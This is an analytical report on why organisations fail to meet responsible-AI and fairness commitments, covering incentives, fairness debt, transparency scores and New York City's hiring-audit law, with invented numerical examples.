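*Position: Responsible Practices and Model Performance are Not Competing Goals* (2026) disputes the idea that responsibility comes at the expense of performance, and argues that many deployed systems fail because developers neglect responsibility as a design requirement. The example is consistent with this, because helping Group B makes the system more accurate overall. But that work still competes with other work for the team's time, and the team chooses the other work.

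Changing the targets would change the result. A team could have a target for its worst-served group, or its performance review could take into account whether it kept the difference between groups within a limit. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which some employees' performance targets included good documentation, so they kept producing it even though it was laborious. More often, leaders express support but leave the targets unchanged. One of Duran's participants said that leaders professed to love responsible AI but did not include it in the objectives the company used to measure success.

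Budgets show which commitments an organisation prioritises. Several of Ahlawat's interviewees were laid off shortly before or after their interviews. One company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a volunteer took over some of the work. Where the law protected some ethics work, that work could crowd out the rest, because staff who moved to legal compliance had less time to explain systems to users or give them more control.

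### Short deadlines and misused toolkits

Time would still be a problem even with better incentives. Product teams typically plan in cycles of two weeks to three months. Collecting new data from a group that a system serves badly can easily take longer, so an ethics team that joins near the end has to choose from the fixes still available. One interviewee had stopped recommending new data collection for this reason.

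The fixes that remain are often crude. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. Filters can also create new disparities. Blocking outputs that mention certain identities may prevent some insults, but it also removes those groups from legitimate answers.

More time would not help a team that misunderstands its tools. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which practitioners did not know the difference between disparate impact, which compares selection rates, and equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. In a 2023 study, many participants ran all the metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the metrics they had picked. On the earlier diabetes figures, the model would pass on true and false positive rates but fail on selection rates and precision,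 and a team could report only the metrics it passed.

Other participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts of a model's behaviour that they did not fully understand, and used the charts to explain away results that should have worried them. So wider use of toolkits is weak evidence that systems have become fairer.

Lawyers, designers and compliance staff may understand what a policy is for but be unable to turn it into a task an engineer can carry out. They also tend to underestimate how much work a fairness test takes. Deng and colleagues recommend mentoring, on-the-job training and tools designed with the people who will use them. However, the whole review includes only two controlled experiments, so there is little evidence about which of these measures improves the finished system.

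### Ten developers and fourteen requirements

Start-ups have the same difficulties and fewer people to deal with them. Practitioners in small companies told researchers that they saw the value of testing for bias but were busy keeping the company in business. A start-up may have nobody who specialises in fairness, and the person who would do the testing is probably also fixing the product.

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives a rare view from inside a start-up where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The company makes software that trains and supports industrial workers, and had about ten people in development and related roles. Its products did not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones did. The researchers extracted 14 requirements from the Act and gave eight members of the development team 90 minutes,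 all the time the company could spare, to decide how to meet them.

The developers sorted the requirements by effort and expected benefit. They readily accepted those that helped users or themselves. For instance, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events, and the developers already wanted better records to investigate customers' complaints, so one piece of software served both purposes. They found they already met some other requirements, such as telling people when they were dealing with AI. Formal risk management, technical documentation and data governance fell in the high-effort, low-benefit corner of the chart, which the team labelled the "Money Pit". The developers saw the first two mainly as work for auditors. Data governance puzzled them because they used other companies' models rather than training their own.

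This result is worrying for fairness, because outsiders often rely on documentation to learn which groups a company tested. Developers who see no use for a record are likely to produce a poor one. The company's small size did make some things easier. Most of the developers could discuss all 14 requirements in one room, and the chief technology officer agreed a 12-month plan whose tasks went into the same system as other development work. After the workshop, seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources.

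The study followed three of the planned actions into practice, which most interviews cannot do. But it covers only one company, and the researcher who led the workshop was also the employee responsible for its success. An outside researcher helped run the workshop, which reduces that problem but does not remove it.

### When three organisations share a system

Many deployed systems now combine work from several companies. A supplier trains a general model, an integrator builds it into a product, and a deployer uses the product on real people. In the hospital example, the division might look like this:

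| | What it controls | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training data and design of the general model | Which patients the finished product affects |
| Integrator | Proxy target, product tests and default settings | How the supplier chose its data, and which groups the hospital's patients belong to |
| Hospital | Score needed for a place, staff procedures and patient records | How either company built and tested its part |

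Deng and colleagues describe cases in which a service provider wants to test for bias, but the necessary personal data belong to a customer who knows little about the design of the underlying model. They borrow the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can no longer see who did what.

A disparity can arise at the boundary between organisations even if everyone tests honestly. Suppose the integrator recommends giving a place to every patient who scores 80 or more. At that level, the system selects 20% of Group A and 16% of Group B. The difference is four percentage points, within the limit of five. The hospital then finds it has too few nurses and raises the required score to 90. Now the system selects 12% of Group A and 6% of Group B. The difference is six points, and the impact ratio has fallen from 0.80 to 0.50. The integrator's test was accurate for the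 product it sold, the hospital was entitled to change the setting, and the supplier never saw either figure.

Some developers see this division as a reason to leave ethics to someone else. One told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that the "applicator" of a technology is responsible for questioning how it is used, because its creator cannot know. But the integrator in the example, as a creator, does know that the required score can change, and could report selection rates at several score levels.

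Organisations can also use contracts to secure commitments from the other organisations involved in a system. In the same study, the organisation behind a support chatbot used contracts to limit how long outside companies could keep its users' data. A hospital could use one to obtain test results from the integrator and, in return, supply selection rates by group. Without such an agreement, each organisation is likely to test only the part it controls.

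### Does the company block a concern, or never recognise it?

Most of the mechanisms so far assume that somebody sees a problem and something prevents a solution. Schiff and colleagues gave an early version of this explanation. Alongside the excess of tools, they listed four other barriers:

- AI has wider effects than the physical harms from single products that engineers usually consider.
- Responsibility is spread among so many people that each can assume it belongs to another.
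- Engineers tend to define fairness too narrowly, while social scientists may define it too broadly for anyone to build.
- Companies separate the staff who develop a system from those who consider its consequences.

Gupta's (2021) summary, *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*, reports that a later version of the paper added conflicting incentives as a barrier. Schiff and colleagues were reluctant to attribute the problem to bad faith, and described a company as a set of coalitions, some with sincere ethical concerns and others more interested in profit or reputation. They proposed putting technical and non-technical staff on the same teams and having them measure a system's effects on people's well-being before and after release. They illustrated this with a case study of forest restoration, but did not test whether removing any of the barriers leads to better systems. Ruster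 (2025) argues in *Responsible AI Practices* that the barriers extend across whole organisations, while existing technical remedies are narrow.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel examine what happens before anyone meets a barrier. They studied anti-trafficking work, which has a shared purpose, so commercial motives cannot easily explain all the differences they found. In their account, people may fail to recognise a concern, recognise it but give it less weight than another goal, lack the power to act on it, or build a solution that nobody uses or maintains.

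In the interviews, an investigator described combining visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records to find victims, but had almost nothing to say when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling by race or nationality. Another participant, who had worked in both universities and law enforcement, questioned the vulnerability categories themselves, because a man can never be classed as highly vulnerable if only women and children qualify. A third wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for detecting forced labour but had no budget or contacts, and the prototype remained unfinished. Elsewhere, tools fell out of use when staff left.

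Do-Ngoc and Carmel interpret the investigator's answer as a sign that a profession can make some harms hard to perceive. That may be right, but a short answer is weak evidence, because the investigator could have understood the risk and preferred not to discuss it. The study relies on people's descriptions of their work rather than on observation. The two accounts overlap more than the argument over the word "gap" suggests, because a lack of power or money is a barrier in both. They differ most when nobody at the company is concerned about a harm. Extra time and authority help an employee who is already worried about Group B, but may do nothing if the whole team regards the choice of data as purely technical.

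Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object to the metaphor of bridging a gap between principles and practices. They argue that it implies the two are separate, that work proceeds in a line from one to the other, and that neither changes. They found none of this in their fieldwork with three start-ups, where people revised principles and practices together as their values and circumstances changed. All three were actively reworking their principles, so they are the kind of company where the metaphor would fit worst. It may fit better at a large company that published its principles years ago and whose product teams had no part in writing them.

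Even a principle that develops through practice can become narrower. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* argues that a value narrows as its advocates assemble the people needed to act on it, often without anyone intending this. Since some narrowing is inevitable, the paper suggests asking how easily outsiders' complaints can reverse it.

Better evidence could separate these accounts. Suppose independent investigators find 100 fairness problems in a company's products, and the company's records show that its staff had noticed 60 of them and fixed 20:

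share fixed = share noticed × share of noticed problems fixed = 60% × 33% = 20%

If barriers to action are the main trouble, giving staff more time and authority should raise the share of noticed problems that they fix. Doubling that share would lead to 40 repairs, but no increase could take the total above 60, because staff never noticed the other 40 problems. If staff mainly fail to recognise problems, involving patients or other affected people early should raise the number noticed. With 90 problems noticed and the same rate of repair, the company would fix 30. A large company could assign these changes to different teams at random and compare the results. It could test incentives in the same way, by giving some teams a fairness target but no extra time or training. Anonymous reports would help to distinguish employees who failed to notice a problem from those who noticed and kept quiet.

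To resolve the dispute about the metaphor, researchers would need a different record, with dated versions of each commitment and the reasons for every change. If a team measures a difference of seven points and then raises its limit from five to eight, it may have learned something about what fairness requires, as Ruster and Davis's account allows, or it may have given up. It matters whether the team had a reason other than the failed test, and whether anyone in Group B had a say. Companies hold most of these records, and Deng and colleagues report that researchers still struggle to get access to the people who could explain them.

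## How unmet commitments build up after release

When developers postpone a fairness fix to a later version, the system keeps making decisions and treats more people wrongly. The fix may also become harder to make. Software engineers have long compared postponed work to debt, and researchers now apply the comparison to ethics and fairness.

### Technical debt and ethical debt

Technical debt is the future work created by a shortcut that saves time or money now. The principal is the work needed to remove the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work it causes until then. Suppose a programmer copies a tax calculation into five programs because a shared version would take another week. Whenever the tax rules change, someone has to edit all five programs and may miss one. *Software Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Freire and Fronchetti, 2024) cites studies that put the interest at 25% of development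 effort. It also acknowledges that the debt can be a good investment if the team knows about it and manages it well. Copying the calculation would be sensible, for example, if the company planned to replace all five programs within a few months.

Machine learning makes the eventual cost of postponed work harder to predict. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that quick successes with machine learning commonly lead to massive maintenance costs. The causes they listed include dependence on data and changes in the outside world, so a model can get worse even if nobody has touched its code.

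In the World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* (2023), Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics, compared technical debt with ethical debt, the harm from foreseeable problems left alone at release. She quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it a fatal error to "worry about things that can be fixed later". That attitude may be reasonable for a broken button, but it is much less so for a system that reinforces discrimination, because the people who take on ethical debt are rarely the ones it harms. Petrozzino's *Who pays for ethical debt in AI?* (2021) raises the same concern in its title.

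Ethical debt can build up without anyone deciding to take a risk, and without a failed test to alert the team. *Foresight for ethical AI* describes developers who presume that their tool is ethical and ignore its consequences until harm appears. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (2021) reviewed 21 studies and found ethical debt in six of them. It also noted that a system can meet every technical requirement while an ethical concern remains.

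How much a team could have foreseen is often disputed. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, 2025) describes ethical debt as the result of building and using AI without anticipating its potential ethical issues, which could include issues that hardly anyone would have predicted. Fiesler expects companies to plead unintended consequences and finds this disingenuous, given how many examples of biased systems researchers have published. A company that used cost as a proxy for illness in 2015 could perhaps say that it hadn't expected the resulting bias, but a company that made the same choice after Obermeyer and colleagues published their study in 2019 could not.

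### Eight causes of fairness debt

Software engineers apply this idea to bias under the name "fairness debt". De Souza Santos and colleagues define it as design, programming or management choices that bring short-term benefits but make later changes costly or impossible, with significant effects on society. They reviewed 39 papers and sorted the causes of unfair software into eight types. The table shows how many papers they linked to each cause.

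| Cause | Where the bias comes from | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Developers' own assumptions | 5 |
| Requirements | Specifications that overlook some users | 3 |
| Design | Choices about the system's structure and screens | 14 |
| Historical | Past decisions that survive in data or rules | 3 |
| Training | Data that represent some groups badly | 10 |
| Model | Errors and simplifications in the model | 9 |
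| Testing | Tests that do not look for unfairness | 3 |
| Societal | Inequality and norms outside the project | 2 |

These counts reflect what software researchers write about and are weak evidence of how often each cause occurs. Requirements may cause problems more often than the count of three papers suggests, because a mistake in them can carry through to all later stages of development. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bias in the requirements can become a bias in design or testing.

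In an invented example, a benefits office orders a system to decide applications for help with rent, and asks its staff what an application should contain. The staff all receive a monthly salary, assume everyone does, and ask for three monthly payslips. But many people in Group B earn daily wages, because employers rarely offer them permanent jobs. The designers follow the requirement and build an online form with three upload boxes and no other way to prove income.

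The developers then train a model on the office's old decisions. Some caseworkers had distrusted uneven incomes and refused people who qualified, so the records contain their mistakes. The developers also discard applications with fewer than three payslips as incomplete, which removes most of Group B. From the few that remain, the model learns to associate an uneven income with refusal. Finally, the developers test it on a sample of the same records and count a decision as correct if it matches the caseworker's. Its decisions match 95% of the time in both groups, so it passes.

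The test misses the problem because the payslip requirement has already filtered the test data. A better test would reveal the disparity, but the office would still have to change the form, collect records from people paid daily, check the old decisions and retrain the model. If the staff had spoken to a few casual workers at the start, they could have added another way to prove income.

### What the studies measured

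There is little evidence that fairness debt builds up over time. De Souza Santos and colleagues searched leading software-engineering conferences and journals from 2014 to 2023. Of the 39 papers they found, the earliest was from 2017, and 22 concerned software testing. Fifteen gave no concrete example of the discrimination they were meant to address. The search also left out medical, legal and social research, where much of the evidence about deployed systems appears. The review is a reasonable list of possible causes, but it doesn't follow any system over time, and it leaves measuring fairness debt to future work.

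Three later papers by overlapping research teams report interviews with practitioners. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024) and *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) each cover 22 people, and *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) covers 25. All three describe the same four projects and give the same interview dates, 1 June to 5 July 2024, so they are best treated as one study of one company, a Brazilian software firm with about 1,200 employees.

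In the 2024 paper, one participant said that a model had recognised actions only when white people performed them. After release, the teams responded to bias by collecting more varied data or retraining models, and one participant described being in "a crisis management situation". In the 2025 paper, practitioners said that time pressure had kept them from investigating bias thoroughly. Several had not fully tested how their models would react to large changes in the data, although such changes are a common cause of problems after release.

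The 2026 paper adds internal documents and observation of the company's online discussions, some of it as late as February 2026. It lists six warning signs, which it calls bias smells after the "code smells" that programmers use to spot technical debt:

- a simplified picture of the setting in which the system will work
- unbalanced data
- unsuitable metrics
- improvised testing
- little thought about differences among users
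- a development team whose members have similar backgrounds.

The signs can reinforce each other, since a team of similar people may not notice who is missing from its data. One participant, discussing whether to make all the training images black and white, said that the system would work but "this could become a problem in the future, right?" This is very close to deciding to accept a later problem in exchange for a system that works now.

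Several participants linked overlooked bias to later expense, such as retraining a model or removing the influence of some of its training data. But de Souza Santos and colleagues did not measure those costs, or test whether projects with more warning signs produced systems that treated groups less equally. One project translated sign language, one modelled industrial processes for an oil company, one explored language models in education, and one guided a robot that applies lipstick. As described, none of them decides who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, which are the uses that cause most concern about unequal outcomes.

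Broccia and colleagues studied hiring, a more consequential kind of decision, at a machinery company and a public higher-education institution. They went through each process step by step with employees and identified possible sources of unfairness in up to 27% of its elements, which employees confirmed were relevant. The 27% refers to places where unfairness could arise, not to unfair decisions. To show that fairness debt accumulates, researchers would have to record the warning signs at release and then measure disparities and hours of repair work over several years.

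### How the harm adds up

Calculating the growth in harm doesn't require a theory of debt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the benefits office decides 50,000 applications a year from Group B and wrongly refuses 8% of them, compared with 5% of those from Group A.

extra wrongful refusals a year = decisions × difference in error rates = 50,000 × (8% − 5%) = 1,500

The next table compares a difference that stays at three percentage points with one that widens by a point each year.

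| Year | Extra refusals, steady difference | Running total | Widening difference | Extra refusals | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3 points | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4 points | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 5 points | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 6 points | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 7 points | 3,500 | 12,500 |

In the steady case, an auditor who tests the system every year for five years will find the same three-point difference each time and may conclude that nothing has got worse, even though there have been 7,500 extra refusals. In the other case, the difference might widen because the applicants change (a form of fairness drift) or because the office retrains the model on its own refusals (a feedback loop). Repairing the system after two years instead of five would prevent 4,500 extra refusals in the steady case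 and 9,000 in the widening one.

The 1,500 covers only the difference between the groups. The office wrongly refuses 4,000 Group B applications a year in total, and the applicants behind the other 2,500 have equally valid complaints. The figures also count decisions rather than people, so someone who applies every year may appear five times.

Appeals could reduce the harm or make it less equal. Suppose 40% of wrongly refused applicants in Group A appeal and win, but only 10% in Group B do, perhaps because fewer of them have an adviser. After appeals, 3% of Group A's applications and 7.2% of Group B's end in a wrongful refusal. The gap has grown from 3 percentage points to 4.2, or 2,100 refusals a year, although the model hasn't changed.

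### Does repair cost more the longer it waits?

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that later fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort. This study, the best general evidence available, does not support the common belief among software engineers that a fault becomes harder to fix the longer it remains. Claims that fairness repairs always get harder with time therefore need their own evidence, and the interviews at the Brazilian company provide only opinions. Waiting might even help with some repairs, since after a year the benefits office could have more records from people with daily wages and a better model to train on them.

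Menzies and colleagues measured the effort needed to resolve problems in software projects, but an office that repairs an unfair system may also have to find and compensate the people it wrongly refused, and this work grows with every decision. Suppose the system refuses 30% of Group B's applications, or 15,000 a year. The office doesn't know which of these are the 4,000 wrongful refusals, so it has to check them all. If each file takes an hour, the review will take 15,000 hours after one year and 75,000 after five. The five-year review is a year's work for more than 40 people, not including compensation.

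Other systems may also come to depend on the model's output. Sculley and colleagues call these systems "undeclared consumers" when the model's owners do not know about them. The council's fraud team might use the refusals to choose whom to investigate, and the schools department might use them to decide who gets free meals. Correcting the model will not change decisions those departments have already made, and it could disrupt rules they had adjusted to fit the old results. The benefits office would first have to find out who was using its data.

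Meanwhile, the people who built the system leave. A new developer may see the three upload boxes and not know that anyone chose them, or why. If the office deletes applicants' documents after two years, nobody can check the older refusals.

Procedures change as well. The office may have cut its caseworkers from 40 to 15 once the system took over routine applications. Switching the system off for a month would have been easy in the first year, but now the office would have to hire and train people first. Local advice centres may now tell people who are paid daily not to bother applying, and those people will not come back just because the model has improved. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* warns of this kind of problem, noting that minor changes to data or software usually cannot remove an ethical fault once it is deeply embedded.

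### Is it really a debt?

Unlike a borrower, who has to repay a loan, the benefits office gains from its shortcut while the applicants bear most of the cost. Suppose it saved £100,000 by not collecting better data, and each wrongful refusal costs an applicant £2,000. The 1,500 extra refusals then cost Group B £3 million a year. The office keeps that money too, so its accounts show two savings and no debt. A team with technical debt has a reason to reduce it because the debt slows the team's own work, but the benefits office has no such reason to collect better data unless someone outside imposes one, such as a court that orders it to pay compensation.

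Some organisations do bear part of the cost themselves. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a mathematical model, tested with credit-score data, to show that under certain conditions a fairer lending policy later costs the lender less. The comparison with debt fits a company in that position better.

Money cannot make up for every unmet commitment. The office can pay a family the £2,000 it was owed, but the family may already have lost its home. A patient whom a hospital passed over may have died. The idea that technical debt can be a good investment does not apply to these cases, because nobody asked the family or the patient whether to take the risk.

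Usually nobody keeps a record of unmet commitments, as a lender would of a debt. To do so, the office would need to know each applicant's group, the correct decision and the date, but its system records only the decision it made. Fiesler points out that technology companies rarely identify these problems in public, and that outside researchers and campaigners do much of the work of identifying them after the harm has happened.

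De Souza Santos and colleagues defend the term "fairness debt" on practical grounds. They note that "technical debt" spread quickly in industry because it helped business managers and technical staff discuss software quality, and they hope that "fairness debt" will do the same for bias. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) had a similar aim in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*. They reviewed 60 studies and described 31 types of debt in AI systems, including ethical debt, partly to help engineers see problems that might otherwise stay hidden until something failed. Managers who would dismiss a complaint about justice might well act on the same problem if it were presented as overdue repair work.

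That is a good reason to keep the word, provided the list includes the harm to other people. An entry that reads "retrain model, six weeks" gives only the time the office would spend, and a busy manager can postpone it again. The entry could also state that each month of delay means about 125 extra wrongful refusals in Group B, name the person responsible and set a date for the repair. Without a date, managers may come to treat the delay as something they have approved.

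## What outside checks find and what they miss

Few organisations keep a list of the commitments they have not met, so outsiders have to look for evidence. Researchers can score what a company publishes, and a government can require the company to test its system and post the results, as New York City has done for hiring software since 2023.

### Scores built from company documents

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. Two researchers looked for evidence in each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, and each scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.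 The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may have kept it without describing how, sometimes for a good reason. For example, most of the companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but publishing the details of that protection could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything.

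The scores can also be too generous. Four indicators cover ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and companies with no models that generate either received all four points automatically. Anthropic's score of 80% includes these points and would be 77% without them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

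These scores are weak evidence about unequal outcomes. The title of the seventh commitment mentions "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but the text beneath it lists other goals, so the researchers scored it on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. Adobe received no point for its published research on AI fairness because the researchers did not count it as safety research. A separate indicator covers reporting on societal risks such as bias. Seven companies earned that point, but Amazon did so with tests for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism.

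The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the fall as a sign that AI companies became less transparent. Some did, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power and energy used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. But 55 of the indicators were new, and only nine stayed the same. Four companies were also new to the index and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be 49, so about half of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored.

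A company's willingness to take part also affects its score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit their own reports fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that did not submit their own. They then sent all 13 companies their initial scores, and the clarifications and corrections that followed raised the average score by 9.7 points. A company can therefore improve its score by responding to the researchers, without changing a model. That is reasonable for an index of disclosure, but it makes the index a poor measure of how companies behave.

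None of the index's 100 one-line definitions mentions bias or fairness. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. An outsider would need to know those effects to tell whether a deployed model serves some groups worse than others.

Broader surveys examine each company in less detail. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) uses public disclosures and survey responses from nearly 3,000 companies, and concludes that many publish AI strategies without making clear how they carry them out. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* states that 44% had an AI strategy and 10% had publicly committed to following a governance framework. Thomson Reuters adds that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments and that fewer than one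 in ten conduct ethical or human rights assessments. Because the data come from what companies disclose, some of the 72% may conduct assessments without reporting them.

Researchers can also question people inside companies. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* rates organisations from 0 to 4 on strategy, risk management, data and technology, and operating model, and reports an average of 2.0. Staff in legal, engineering, finance and other roles answer the survey, and someone who helped write a policy may not know whether the product teams follow it. A good strategy can also offset poor testing in the average. If the four areas count equally, a company with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1 gets the same 2.0 as one that scores 2 in each.

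All of these scores can rise or fall while companies' conduct stays the same. Suppose 60 of 100 companies test their systems for bias and half of those publish the results, so an outsider counts 30. If 80% of the testers publish the following year, the count rises to 48, even though the same 60 companies are testing.

### What New York's hiring law requires

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required both testing and disclosure for automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describe the duties, which leave the employer a lot to decide.

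| | What the law requires | What the employer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An audit if the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions | How much weight its staff give the output |
| Test | A bias audit by an independent auditor every year | Which auditor to hire, and whether to pool its data with other employers' |
| Calculation | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined | Whether to test for anything else, such as age or disability |
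| Publication | A summary of the results on a website and a notice to candidates | Where on its website to put the summary |
| Response | Nothing, however low the impact ratio | Whether to keep, change or drop the tool |

Whether the law applies depends on how an employer uses the software, so two employers with identical tools can have different duties. An employer might give the software's score a weight of 30% and give interviews and qualifications 35% each. It could then argue that the law doesn't apply, because the software doesn't outweigh either of the other factors. But if nearly all candidates get between 68 and 72 in the interview, while their software scores run from 20 to 95, the interview can change their totals by at most 1.4 points and the software can change them by up to 22.5. The software then affects who gets the job far more than the interview does, despite its smaller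 official weight.

For tools that select or reject people, the auditor compares selection rates across groups. For tools that give a score, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of candidates, the disparity at that cutoff could be much larger than the one the audit reports.

The notice must tell candidates that they can request an alternative process or an accommodation. *Null Compliance* points out that the employer does not have to provide an alternative unless another law requires one, for instance because of a disability. A candidate who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

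The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. Many employers aim for 0.8 because, under the four-fifths rule, a lower ratio can prompt an investigation. Employers have a reason to keep a bad result private, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue under federal law, while the city's penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the higher rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost $547,500, and a federal case could cost much more. Illinois instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions in January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

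### What job applicants could find

*Null Compliance* tested whether an ordinary applicant could find the audits. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of mainly firms that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students looked for audit reports and notices as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students had found and emailed the employers in case the search had missed something.

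The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. They often had to sort through privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits, and only 31% of the documents the students thought might be bias audits turned out to be. None of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

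These findings do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may use no such tool, or may use one in a way the law does not cover. It may also have sent its notice by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not submit applications. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, in which an outsider who finds no audit or notice cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law or hiding a bad result. Suppose five of 100 employers publish an audit. The compliance rate is 50% if the law applies to ten of the 100, but about 6% if it applies to 80. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could check.

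The study's sample leans towards professional jobs, and the search took place within months of the law coming into force, so employers may have published more since then. But the main difficulty would affect a larger or later study too, because it comes from how the law defines its scope.

The published audits' results are also suspicious. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors of hiring tools said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The *Null Compliance* researchers also knew of an employer that, before their study began, had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not answer their questions and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

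Selective publication could easily produce figures like these. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If half of the employers with good results publish them, but only one in 20 of those with bad results do, the public will see 30 good audits and two bad ones. Good results will make up 94% of published audits but only 60% of all audits.

The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors omitted a fifth of the impact ratios from the published reports for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. The rule is meant to prevent misleading results from small numbers, but it uses a group's share of the data rather than its size. In a set of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, although that is enough people to estimate a selection rate to within about two percentage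 points.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An employer with few applicants may not have enough data for a useful audit. *Null Compliance* reports that the city's final rule therefore lets employers that use the same vendor's model pool their data, as long as each employer that relies on the audit has contributed its own. One employer's results can still hide another's, as these invented figures show.

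| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer Y | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.67 |
| Pooled data | 70 of 200 (35%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.86 |

Employer X selects women at three-fifths of the rate for men, and Employer Y selects men at two-thirds of the rate for women, so both ratios are below 0.8. When the employers pool their data, the disparities partly offset each other, and each employer can post a ratio of 0.86, but women who apply to Employer X are still at the same disadvantage.

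Pooling data can hide one employer's disparity even when the disparities run in the same direction. Suppose a small employer selects 10 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, a ratio of 0.40, and pools its data with a large employer that selects 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women. The pooled ratio is 0.94. The small employer satisfies the rule by contributing its data, but it supplies only 40 of the 2,040 records, so it hardly affects the result.

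Pooling can also create a disparity that no individual employer has. If one employer selects half of its 300 male and 100 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 100 male and 300 female applicants, each selects men and women at the same rate. But together they select 160 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.50 times the men's. The difference arises because most of the women applied to the more selective employer, while most of the men applied to the other.

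A pooled audit can still show a vendor how its model performs across many customers, and a small employer's own figures may be too noisy to support any conclusion. The obvious remedy is to publish the pooled result next to the employer's own, with the number of people behind each. Some employers that used the same vendor posted duplicate reports, so the 18 reports in *Null Compliance* included only 13 different ones. The researchers understood the rules to require a unique report from each employer.

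### Who checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga, 2025). She also said the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

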